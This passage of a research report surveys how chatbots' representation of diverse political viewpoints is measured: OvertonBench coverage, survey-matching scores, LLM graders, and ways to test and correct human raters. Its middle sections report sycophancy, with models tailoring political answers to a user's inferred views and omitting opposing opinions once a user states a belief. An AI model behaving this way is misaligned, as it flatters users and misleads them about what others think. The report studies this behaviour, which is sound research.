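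Yet the model contained information about the groups. In one small component of its network, groups with similar opinions had similar representations. Using that component alone, Robbani could predict the survey results 21–31% more accurately than the model's own answers did. Even with this method, Robbani could hardly predict which groups would agree most with a particular question. An instruction to judge an answer "as a gun-rights supporter would" may therefore fail even when a model contains some relevant information.

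Larger models respond to a group's identity, but they can respond too strongly. Feroz and Kunst's *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested whether a language model could make headlines from the liberal channel MSNBC more acceptable to conservatives. The study also had six OpenAI models, up to GPT-5, play participants with the same backgrounds as the real ones. In the first experiment, the language model rewrote the headlines in milder words. All six OpenAI models predicted that this would work, but it had no effect on the 179 Republicans who took part.

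In the second experiment, a model changed how the headlines framed the issue. This time real conservatives found the headlines more trustworthy and were more willing to engage with them. The models mostly predicted the direction correctly but exaggerated some of the effects. Three of them, all older than GPT-5, also predicted that liberals would react badly to the new headlines, which did not happen. All six predicted that the changes would matter more to people who identified strongly with their political side, but the real participants showed no such pattern. The models seem to have overestimated how partisan liberals and conservatives were, much as people do.

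Testing for balance also requires knowing where the middle is. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models to place about 1,000 news articles on a seven-point scale from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). The models classified only 47.6% of the centrist articles correctly and often rated the others as left-leaning. Averaged over all articles, their ratings were 0.26 points too far left.

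That average is weaker evidence than it seems. The models also rated far-right and right-wing articles as much more moderate than their labels, by up to 1.88 points on average, and did the same to a lesser extent with left-wing articles. If the five reported categories had equal numbers of articles, and all the errors on slanted articles pointed towards the middle, the average would be −0.24 even if the errors on centrist articles cancelled out. The labels are also open to dispute, because they came from organisations that rate news outlets, and a centrist outlet can publish an article that leans left.

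Sakhawat and colleagues found that a model's own economic views, as measured by a political questionnaire, did not predict its errors on economic news. So a developer may not get a more accurate grader by choosing one with neutral opinions. But about 96% of the models fell in the same left-libertarian quadrant, so their views may have varied too little to reveal a link.

### The case for using graders anyway

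These studies show that models misjudge groups, but not that they do so more than human raters, because none of the studies had people make the same predictions. A grader can improve on human raters without being right about everyone. For example, Democrats guessed that 35% of Republicans would agree about learning from the past, when the true figure was 93%. A model that guessed 70% would also be badly wrong, but it would be much more useful than a rater who guessed 35%.

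Some evidence suggests that models could do well. Feroz and Kunst cite a study by Cui, Li and Zhou in which models repeated 156 psychology experiments. The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects, though they generally overstated their size. They reproduced only 46–63% of the interactions, where an effect depends on a second factor. Predicting how Democrats and Republicans will react differently to the same answer means predicting an interaction.

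Researchers could easily run a fair comparison using survey questions published after a model's training ended, so that the results could not have been in its training data. They would ask the model and a sample of Democrats what share of Republicans agreed with each statement, then compare both sets of guesses with the survey results. To test grading itself, they would ask the model and the Democrats to predict how Republicans rated a set of AI answers.

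Developers can also give a grader information that human raters lack. If pollsters have asked gun-rights supporters about background checks, the developer can put the result in the instructions so the grader doesn't have to estimate their views. The grader can use a hundred such figures for every answer, which would exhaust a human rater. But polls cover only some questions, and a percentage doesn't show whether gun-rights supporters would find a particular sentence insulting.

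A grader's consistency also has drawbacks. A single grader applies the same idea of gun owners to every answer, so its errors cannot cancel out as some of a thousand raters' errors would. Because its scores are steady, they also don't reveal those errors.

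## Asking members of each group to rate for themselves

A developer who wants to know what gun owners think of an answer can ask them directly instead of relying on other raters' guesses or a grader's assumptions. Each person states their own view and rates how well the answer represents it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used this method to build OvertonBench, a benchmark for AI models.

### From votes to viewpoints

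OvertonBench has 60 questions that facts alone cannot settle. Fifteen are political and come from the 2025 study in which Americans judged the slant of AI answers. The other 45 concern values and everyday life, such as whether piracy is theft or whether children should look after their parents in old age. After a pilot with 100 people, the researchers dropped political questions if nearly everyone agreed, most people took no side, or few people cared about the issue.

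Each of the 1,208 participants received three questions, so about 60 people answered each one. For every question, a participant did three things in this order:

1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well each represented that view.
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

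Writing came first, so participants had committed themselves to a view before a chatbot could put a better one in front of them.

The researchers then grouped participants by viewpoint, using an algorithm adapted from Polis, an online tool for large public discussions. The algorithm groups people who voted alike and determines the number of groups from their votes. It found between 3 and 19 groups on the political questions, whereas Anthropic's paired prompts assume that every topic has two sides. Participants approved of 85% of the statements by people in their own group and 49% of those by others. Some difference was inevitable because the algorithm had formed the groups from these same votes. A separate measure showed only moderate separation between the groups, so neighbouring viewpoints overlap.

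An answer's coverage is then:

> coverage = viewpoints whose holders rate the answer at least 4 on average / all viewpoints

The gun-control scores in the earlier worked example, 0.33 unweighted and about 0.66 weighted by popularity, are the real scores of OpenAI's o4-mini. The model satisfied only people who wanted stricter laws and those with a mixed position. About a third of the participants, presumably including the firmest supporters of gun rights, held the four viewpoints it missed. The other seven models covered none of the six viewpoints.

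### How the models scored

A model's score is its average coverage, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions.

| Model | All 60 questions | All questions, weighted by popularity | 15 political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
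| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

The typical model failed to satisfy about three in five viewpoints. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared the models' scores with those of hypothetical models. One that satisfied a single viewpoint on every question would score 0.17, and all eight real models did better. One that always satisfied only the largest group would have a weighted score of 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 did better. The models therefore often failed to satisfy even the most popular viewpoint. The score rises to 0.69 if a viewpoint counts as covered when at least one of the eight answers satisfied it, so all eight models failed to satisfy some of the same viewpoints.

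The table is a poor guide to which model is best. Most of the differences are within the margin of error, and DeepSeek V3 came first overall but last on politics. The models also date from early 2025 or just before, so the scores do not describe today's chatbots.

It is also unclear whether a single answer could reach 1.0. An answer that gives six viewpoints a sentence each might leave the holders of all six feeling only partly represented.

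### Predicting the ratings with a model

Recruiting 1,208 people for every new model would be slow and expensive, so the researchers tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings on the political questions. They gave it a participant's written view and their ratings of other answers to the same question. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Using the average of the participant's other seven ratings as the prediction gave an error of 0.70 points, so Gemini improved on it only slightly.

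The automated scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human ones, but this overstates how well they agree. Poole-Dayan and colleagues replaced one model's human ratings at a time, kept the human ratings for the other seven, and averaged the results. Comparing all eight automated scores with all eight human scores gives a rank correlation of only about 0.26. Much of the drop is due to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked seventh in the human scores and first in Gemini's. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68.

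The automated version can therefore roughly place a new model among models that people have already rated. Its makers suggest a similar use, which is to narrow down the candidates with it and then ask people about the finalists. They also used it to score three models from the second half of 2025. Grok 4 got 0.35, GPT-5.1 got 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.19, the lowest score of any model on the political questions. Since the prediction for Claude was wrong by 0.10, the first two scores are weak evidence of how those models rank.

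### Why coverage and slant can disagree

Models with higher coverage tended to look more slanted in the study of perceived slant, but the correlation of −0.41 is based on only seven models and 15 questions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or moderately positive. For example, o4-mini had the highest coverage on these questions but ranked as the second most slanted model in the perceived-slant study.

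An answer could still do well on one of the two measures and badly on the other. Suppose there are six viewpoints on gun laws, four of which favour tightening them in some way. An answer that satisfies people who hold those four and ignores the other two has a coverage of 0.67 and looks left-leaning. An answer that says only that the issue is complex and both sides have a point looks neutral, but it may satisfy nobody and have a coverage of 0. An answer that satisfied people with all six viewpoints would probably do well on both measures, so the conflict arises when answers are incomplete.

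If participants share a mistaken idea of where the middle of public opinion lies, every slant score can shift. That mistake doesn't affect coverage scores, because participants compare an answer only with their own view.

### Comparing models with recorded opinion

Researchers can also do without raters and compare a model's output with opinions that people have already expressed. Santurkar and colleagues did this in 2023 with multiple-choice surveys. They recorded the probability a model gave to each option and measured how far this was from the answers of the public or of a particular group:

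> match = 1 − (average number of steps between the two sets of answers / (number of options − 1))

Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a group's answers split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A model that always says "a great deal" gives the group's most common answer, but 30% of the group are one step away from it, 20% are two steps away and 10% are three, an average of one step. The largest possible distance is three steps, so the match is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model therefore scores lower for making a group look more uniform than it is.

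By this measure, each of the 60 groups in the study resembled the American public more closely than any of the nine models did. All the models matched people over 65 and widowed people poorly. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually improved the match, but only modestly.

A good match with overall public opinion can hide errors about individual groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives an invented example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall 50% but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

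The results also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the 500 questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' 70–77% of the time. That share fell to 14–43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and rose to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

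The models may have taken the opening words as an instruction to play a conservative. But Törnberg and Schimmel found a weaker version of the same pattern when the user claimed to work for a conservative or progressive think tank, which is less likely to be read as an instruction to play a role. They also asked the models which answer an unidentified user wanted. The models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time and usually described the user as a researcher or pollster. A model's default survey answers may therefore partly reflect a guess about who is asking.

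Multiple-choice answers also differ from what chatbots usually write. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) introduced PluralEval, a method for free text, in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. They collected about 1,200 Reddit discussions of economics, politics and personal conflicts, split the comments into single claims, and grouped claims that expressed the same opinion. They then asked models to list several plausible opinions on each topic, and used another model to check how many of the commenters' opinions appeared in the list.

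Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed, because the models left out opposing opinions. GPT-4.1 also became worse at judging what other people thought. It correctly picked which of two opinions about a personal conflict had received more votes on Reddit 77.4% of the time without a stated belief and 71.2% of the time with one. So a chatbot that covers many views when Ruth asks a neutral question may cover fewer once she says she favours stricter gun laws.

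PluralEval doesn't require raters to guess what a group thinks, but it relies on a model to judge whether two texts express the same opinion. In a test on 100 pairs, Mundada and colleagues found that the model agreed with human judges 80% of the time. Most of its errors were lenient, matching opinions that were on the same topic but subtly different. It might, for example, treat accepting some background checks as the same opinion as accepting all of them. This leniency probably inflates every model's coverage, though it matters less for comparisons between models. The researchers also did not test whether people whose opinions appeared in a list felt represented by it. Reddit's users are also disproportionately male.

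### Who counts as the group?

OvertonBench groups people by how they vote, so a group can be very small. Of the 61 people who answered a question about gay conversion therapy, 50 held one of two viewpoints. The algorithm gave each of the other 11 a separate viewpoint, and the unweighted score counted each of them as much as a large group. On the death penalty, DeepSeek R1 covered four of nine viewpoints, but only four of the 61 participants held any of those four.

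Weighting by popularity fixes this, but then a model is penalized very little for ignoring a small group. A developer who cares about such a group has to recruit more of its members. If 5% of people hold a view, it takes about 600 participants to find 30 who hold it. The gun-control question had 59 participants, so the conclusion that o4-mini had satisfied people who held the mixed position was based on three ratings.

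Groups formed by votes also differ from the groups people usually talk about. Gun owners may hold any of the six viewpoints on gun control, so a developer who wants their ratings has to ask participants whether they own a gun. Poole-Dayan and colleagues matched their sample to the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. But all the participants did paid online studies, and gun owners who do so may differ from those who don't.

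*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of research up to October 2026, found only four eligible works on covering a range of views. All four treated the population as a whole rather than measuring coverage separately for a particular country or social group. Nobody seems to have tested, for example, whether an answer about Evangelicals covers the different views Evangelicals themselves hold.

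### When members disagree or enjoy flattery

Suppose 60% of the people who hold a view rate an answer 5 and the rest rate it 2. Most of them feel fully represented, but the average is 3.8, so OvertonBench does not count the view as covered. This conflicts with the researchers' definition, which requires only that a majority of a view's holders feel represented. Averaging may also help explain why models so often missed the largest group, since a larger group can contain more disagreement.

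Poole-Dayan and colleagues lowered the cut-off in steps from 4 to 3.6 to see how much it mattered. The top three models stayed the same, but the correlation between the old and new rankings implies that about five of the 28 pairs of models typically switched order. Publishing the share of each group that gave a 4 or 5 would show disagreement within the group, which an average hides.

Members can also be wrong about what their own side thinks, but that does not matter if they report only their own views. In the earlier example, 63 gun-rights supporters privately accept background checks, and each believes that few others do. If they all answer honestly, the researchers will still count 63. But if the question is "Does this represent gun-rights supporters?" instead of "Does this represent your view?", members also have to guess what others think, and their mistakes can affect the results.

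Flattery is harder to deal with. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) cites research in which human raters, and the preference models trained on their judgments, sometimes preferred well-written agreement to a correct answer that disagreed. If Ruth tells a chatbot she wants stricter gun laws and it only repeats her view in better prose, she may well say it represents her fully.

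OvertonBench limits this problem because everyone who received a question rated the same eight answers, and the models had not seen any participant's view. An answer that flatters Ruth will probably not satisfy people who disagree with her. But if users stated their views to a chatbot before rating its answers, a developer who trained it on those ratings would be rewarding agreement. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* points out that such a model could reproduce the public's full range of opinion across its conversations while showing each user only their own side. To detect this, the developer could show gun-rights supporters the answer the chatbot wrote for Ruth and ask whether it represents them.

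### What members' ratings cannot show

Each participant looks only for their own view, so they have little reason to mark an answer down for including views that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* therefore argues that an answer needs validity as well as coverage, where validity is the share of its views that people support.

The need is practical because researchers already train models to present several viewpoints. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes one such method and tests the trained models on OvertonBench. Training for coverage alone would encourage long lists of viewpoints.

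Measuring validity means splitting an answer into separate views, merging paraphrases, and checking whether people hold each view. Models are not yet reliable at the first step. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test of how well models distinguish perspectives, found that models overestimated the number of viewpoints in a text and misread concessions. For example, a model might read "Some gun owners admit that checks stop a few criminals, but they still oppose them" as support for background checks, and so count a view that the answer does not contain.

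An answer with perfect coverage and validity could still mislead people outside the group. Gun-rights supporters might highly rate an answer that states their reasons well but falsely adds that most Americans agree with them. People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, so many of these supporters might not notice the error, and a poll would be needed to check the claim.

Members and outsiders can also read the same words differently. Suppose an answer says that gun-rights supporters "want the Second Amendment respected". A supporter who accepts background checks may recognise her view in this sentence, because she thinks such checks are compatible with the Second Amendment. Ruth may conclude from the same sentence that gun-rights supporters reject every check. The supporter's rating is honest, but it doesn't measure what Ruth understood from the answer.

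A developer could test whether the answer misleads outsiders by asking people who favour stricter gun laws to estimate what share of gun-rights supporters accept background checks. Some would read the answer first, and others would read nothing. If the readers' estimates were further from the figure that supporters themselves report, the answer would be misleading them, even if gun-rights supporters had rated it highly.

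## Testing and correcting raters' guesses

Some groups are too small or too hard to reach for their members to rate every answer. Outsiders then have to judge on the group's behalf, and the developer needs them to be what Coyne calls good detectors of a community's beliefs. There are several ways to test and improve their accuracy.

### Testing raters against known polls

A developer can test raters by asking them to estimate the results of existing polls. For example, a rater might guess what share of gun-rights supporters accept background checks or want a national gun register. The developer subtracts the poll figure from each guess to get the rater's error for that group and topic. The developer can then use these errors to choose raters, give more weight to the more accurate ones, or correct their later estimates.

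Ordinary quality checks often reward raters for agreeing with each other rather than for guessing accurately. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) built test questions for annotators from quotes on which nearly all earlier annotators had agreed, and the rules in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) allowed a team to exclude annotators for low agreement with the others. Raters who share a false belief pass such checks even though their guesses don't match poll results.

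Raters can sometimes score well by answering 50% every time, so the test should include questions whose correct answers are far above and far below 50%. It should also be long. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* found that people's estimates of the other party's support for violence and undemocratic practices often changed by 16–23 percentage points from one survey to the next, so a few questions on one day give little information about a rater.

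Correcting estimates is harder than choosing raters. In More in Common's 2018 survey, Democrats underestimated Republicans' support for seven positions by 19 points on average. A developer who knew this might add 19 points to every estimate Democrats gave:

| Republicans' position | Democrats' estimate | Estimate plus 19 | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism still exists | 47% | 66% | 66% |
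| Properly controlled immigration can be good | 52% | 71% | 85% |
| People are right to worry about climate change | 44% | 63% | 46% |

The correction eliminates the error on sexism and reduces it on immigration, but increases it on climate change from 2 points to 17. Across all seven positions, the average error falls from 19 points to about 10. The 10-point figure is too optimistic, because the 19-point correction was calculated from the same seven positions. If the developer corrects each estimate by the average error on the other six, the remaining error is about 12 points.

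The right correction also depends on how the question is worded. Democrats' estimates implied that 49% of Republicans did not think racism still exists, but the actual figure was 21%. Adding 19 points would raise the estimate to 68%, further from the actual figure. The developer therefore has to know the size and direction of the error on each topic, and the polls needed to work that out may be almost enough to answer the question on their own.

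The developer also can't correct a choice between two answers by subtraction, because the rater never gives a percentage. For that task, it would be better to test raters on answers that group members have already rated. Nobody seems to have checked whether people who are good at estimating polls are also good at predicting how a group will react to a text.

### Giving raters the figures

The developer could tell Ruth the poll result before she rates, instead of measuring her error. Bursztyn and Yang reviewed experiments that tried to correct people's beliefs about others, mostly by giving them accurate information. Beliefs moved in the intended direction in every paper but one. In about 40% of the studies, beliefs moved at least halfway to the truth, and they didn't overshoot it in any study.

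Moving a rater's guess halfway to the correct figure may not be enough. In the earlier example of stereotyping, Ruth thought that 78% of gun-rights supporters rejected all background checks, when 30% did. If she moved halfway, she would think that 54% did, and would still mistake a minority for a majority. Keeping the figure on the screen while she rates would be safer than mentioning it once in the instructions.

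People's behaviour changed less than their beliefs. Bursztyn and Yang calculated a persuasion rate for each study, which is roughly the share of people not already doing something who started doing it because of the information. The rate exceeded 10% in about a third of the studies, and nearly all of those measured behaviour straight after giving the information. One study that told people the true share of immigrants had an immediate persuasion rate of 23%. Another, on politicians' ideology, had a rate of 0.4% after more than a week. The studies differed in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that the effects fade. If they do, it should matter less for raters, who can read the figure and give the rating within the same minute.

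Most experiments on political parties had the more ambitious aim of reducing hostility, so their results look less encouraging at first. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* reviewed 67 statistical tests from 12 studies and found only weak evidence that corrections work. In its own experiments, with 2,846 participants, corrections changed what Americans believed about the other party's members, policy views and support for undemocratic practices. They had no consistent effect on hostility to the party or on support for political violence.

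For rating, the change in beliefs matters more than any change in feelings, because Ruth does not have to like gun-rights supporters to notice that an answer misstates their views. Some evidence also comes from outside the United States. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes an experiment in which Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel became more opposed to violence after learning that the other group overwhelmingly opposed it.

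*Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (Druckman, 2023) found that corrections had no effect when people also received competing information. This is more worrying for developers, because a rater may get competing information from the answer she is rating. If a chatbot confidently writes that most gun owners reject every check, it contradicts the figure in the instructions, and she has to decide which to believe.

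No published trial seems to have given AI raters survey figures before they rated. It would be cheap to show figures on a group's views to a random half of the raters from outside that group, then compare how closely each half's ratings match those of members. Groups whose members are difficult to recruit are often missing from polls as well, which is a harder problem. But a developer who surveys 30 members once can reuse the results for thousands of answers.

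### Asking raters to put themselves in someone else's place

An instruction such as "Imagine that you are a gun-rights supporter" is easy to add, but it may not make raters' guesses more accurate. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) tested perspective-taking in 24 experiments, on tasks such as reading emotions from faces, spotting lies and guessing a partner's opinions, and found no consistent improvement in accuracy. When they described their experiments to 336 people, 68% predicted that participants who took the other person's perspective would judge more accurately.

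Their last experiment compared imagining with asking. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent that time asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought they had right |
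|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements | 6.4–7.4 | 13.5–14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

People who imagined their partner's day got slightly fewer answers exactly right than those who did nothing. That difference could be chance, but their predictions were also significantly further from the truth on average. Asking the partner made predictions more accurate, even though partners spoke in ordinary words and predictors had to turn the answers into numbers. People could hardly tell how accurate they were, since everyone thought they had got more than 12 right.

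Couples usually agree on a lot, so a person who stops relying on her own opinion when guessing her partner's gives up a useful clue. Political opponents agree less, and Eyal and colleagues accept that perspective taking can improve accuracy when researchers pick issues on which two sides are already known to differ. But people seem to misjudge opponents mostly through stereotypes. Imagining herself as a gun owner gives Ruth no new facts about gun owners, so she would probably just replace her own reaction with the stereotype.

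### Paying for accuracy

Paying participants made little difference in Carlson and Hill's experiment. Similarly, *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that offering extra money to top performers did not meaningfully improve annotators' accuracy when they checked AI-suggested labels.

Paying people for correct guesses seems to help when they can use the extra effort to learn something. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of ways to reward honest answers, describes an experiment in which participants guessed which of two boxes an experimenter had chosen. They could draw marbles from the chosen box before guessing, but had to do a dull task for each draw. Participants who earned money for a correct guess did more of the tasks, and those who did more guessed better. A rater who has 46 seconds per comment and no access to polls has no similar way to learn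 more before guessing, but a bonus might be worth paying if the developer lets her look things up.

The effect of a bonus also depends on what it rewards. The simplest scheme pays raters for matching one another, so they do best by guessing the popular answer. Lehmann gives the example of a person who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph but types only "lynx", because few others will know the species. Similarly, a rater who knows that most gun owners accept background checks would lose money by saying so if most other raters believed the opposite. In one experiment with Mechanical Turk workers, a more elaborate scheme that compared workers' reports led them to coordinate on false answers that paid better. Workers on a flat fee were more honest.

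The developer should therefore pay outsiders for matching the group's own ratings. Members need to rate only some of the answers because, as Lehmann points out, a reward for accuracy still makes honest reporting the best strategy when each report has only some chance of being checked. Members could rate a random tenth of the answers. The outsiders wouldn't know which tenth, so they would have a reason to take care over all of them.

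### The surprisingly popular rule

These methods all need some information from the group. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a rule that uses only the crowd's responses and can find the correct answer even when most people answer incorrectly. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

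Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% answer "yes", but the group's average prediction is that 75% will. "No" then gets 40% of the votes, more than the predicted 25%, so the rule correctly selects "no" (the capital is Harrisburg). A majority vote would have selected "yes".

To see why this can work, imagine a second world in which Philadelphia really is the capital. More people would say yes there, perhaps 90%. In the model, people know how the vote would go in each world but not which world they live in, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. The real vote of 60% is below the prediction, which shows that the answer is no. Actual respondents behaved roughly this way. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, and those who said no expected to lose the vote.

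Across 490 questions, Prelec and colleagues found that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge questions, which were used in the only study with Mechanical Turk workers. Later results are mixed. Lehmann cites a successful replication of the original study and four other studies in which the rule did little or no better than simpler methods. In three of those four, participants barely beat chance, so there was little knowledge for the rule to extract.

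A developer could use the rule for a factual question about a group, such as whether most gun-rights supporters accept some background checks. If 40% of raters say yes and raters predicted, on average, that 25% would, the rule correctly selects "yes". The rule can fail if the raters who are right think their knowledge is common, which false consensus makes quite likely. Suppose the 40% who say yes predict that 80% will agree with them, and the other 60% predict that 30% will say yes. The average prediction is then 50%, above the actual 40%, so the rule selects "no".

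### Why the rule does not fit questions of value

The argument about two worlds assumes that one of the answers is true. If the question is whether the government *should* tighten gun laws, there may not be one world in which "yes" is correct and another in which it isn't. When 60% say yes and people predicted 75%, the developer learns only that people overestimated support for stricter laws, but the rule would still pick "no". It would pick whichever answer was more popular than people predicted, and surveys of perception gaps suggest that people underestimate support for many views for reasons unrelated to whether those views are right.

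If gun-rights supporters disagree about whether an answer represents them, there is also no single fact about whether it does. The developer can ask whether *most* of them would say it does, which has a single answer, but the result leaves out the rest.

Researchers have begun to suggest this method for training AI. For *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) collected 12,384 responses from 1,152 people, who ranked countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. Most also predicted how others would respond. In one comparison, using these predictions raised the match with the true order from 0.13 to 0.54, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Hosseini and colleagues suggest using the data in work on reward models, but all three subjects have a true order, and there often isn't one when raters judge which answer is better.

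The rule may not carry over to automated graders either. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that the rule did worse than a majority vote at combining language models' answers.

### Rewarding honest answers

Prelec had earlier used the same two questions to decide how much to pay people, in a scheme he called the Bayesian truth serum. It rewards accurate predictions of others' answers, and adds a score for the person's own answer:

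> score = ln(share who gave the answer / share people predicted would give it)

If 60% of people say yes but the crowd predicted 75%, each person who said yes scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, and each person who said no scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. People don't know these figures when they answer, but as Dawes argued, a person's own view is evidence that others share it. Each person should therefore expect her view to be more common than the crowd predicts, so she expects to score highest by answering honestly.

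Pandita and colleagues object that the Bayesian truth serum is poorly suited to judging offensive posts because it needs experts to agree on a single truth. That objection applies better to the surprisingly popular rule, since Prelec designed the serum for subjective questions and it pays people without declaring any answer correct. The serum does assume that everyone starts with the same expectations about the population, which Democrats and Republicans plainly do not, and it needs a fairly large pool of raters for every question.

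Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend such schemes yet. Most studies told participants that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the serum, and this made people more truthful. In one study, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings, but when the donation was real they gave 44%. Those promised a reward for honesty said they would donate 47%. Lehmann warns that the promise may be false, since honesty earns the most only if everyone else is honest too.

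More importantly, the serum won't correct Ruth's mistake, because she sincerely believes that gun-rights supporters reject all background checks. A reward for honesty will only encourage her to say so. The serum would be more useful for group members who hide an unpopular opinion, since it might persuade a gun-rights supporter to admit that she accepts background checks. For a similar purpose, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapts the serum's score into a training reward meant to make language models less sycophantic.

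### What each method costs

| Method | Main cost | Evidence that it improves guesses about others |
|---|---|---|
| Testing raters | Polls, or ratings from some members | Finds errors reliably; corrections work only if errors are similar across topics |
| Showing survey figures | The same, plus reading time | Strong for beliefs; untested with AI raters |
| Taking another's perspective | Almost nothing | Many experiments, no consistent gain |
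| Paying for accuracy | Bonuses, plus members' ratings to check against | Mixed; better when raters can look things up |
| Surprisingly popular rule | An extra question for each item | Good in the original study, mixed since; factual questions only |
| Bayesian truth serum | An extra question, bonuses and a large pool | Sparse; addresses dishonesty, not mistakes |

The cheapest method has the clearest evidence against it. Showing raters figures on what group members think has the best evidence for it and costs little once the figures exist, so the main expense is collecting them.

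A small panel of members can provide both examples to teach outsiders and a test of their guesses. Suppose a developer wants ten gun-rights supporters to rate each of 1,000 answers about guns. That would take 10,000 ratings, but having them rate a random 100 of the answers would take only 1,000. The developer can show outsiders the members' ratings of 50 answers as examples, and use the other 50 to test the outsiders and set their bonuses. Ten ratings per answer are noisy, so even a perfect guesser would miss some of them. But if the outsiders do no better on the test than they would by reporting their own reactions, the developer has a good reason to pay for more members.
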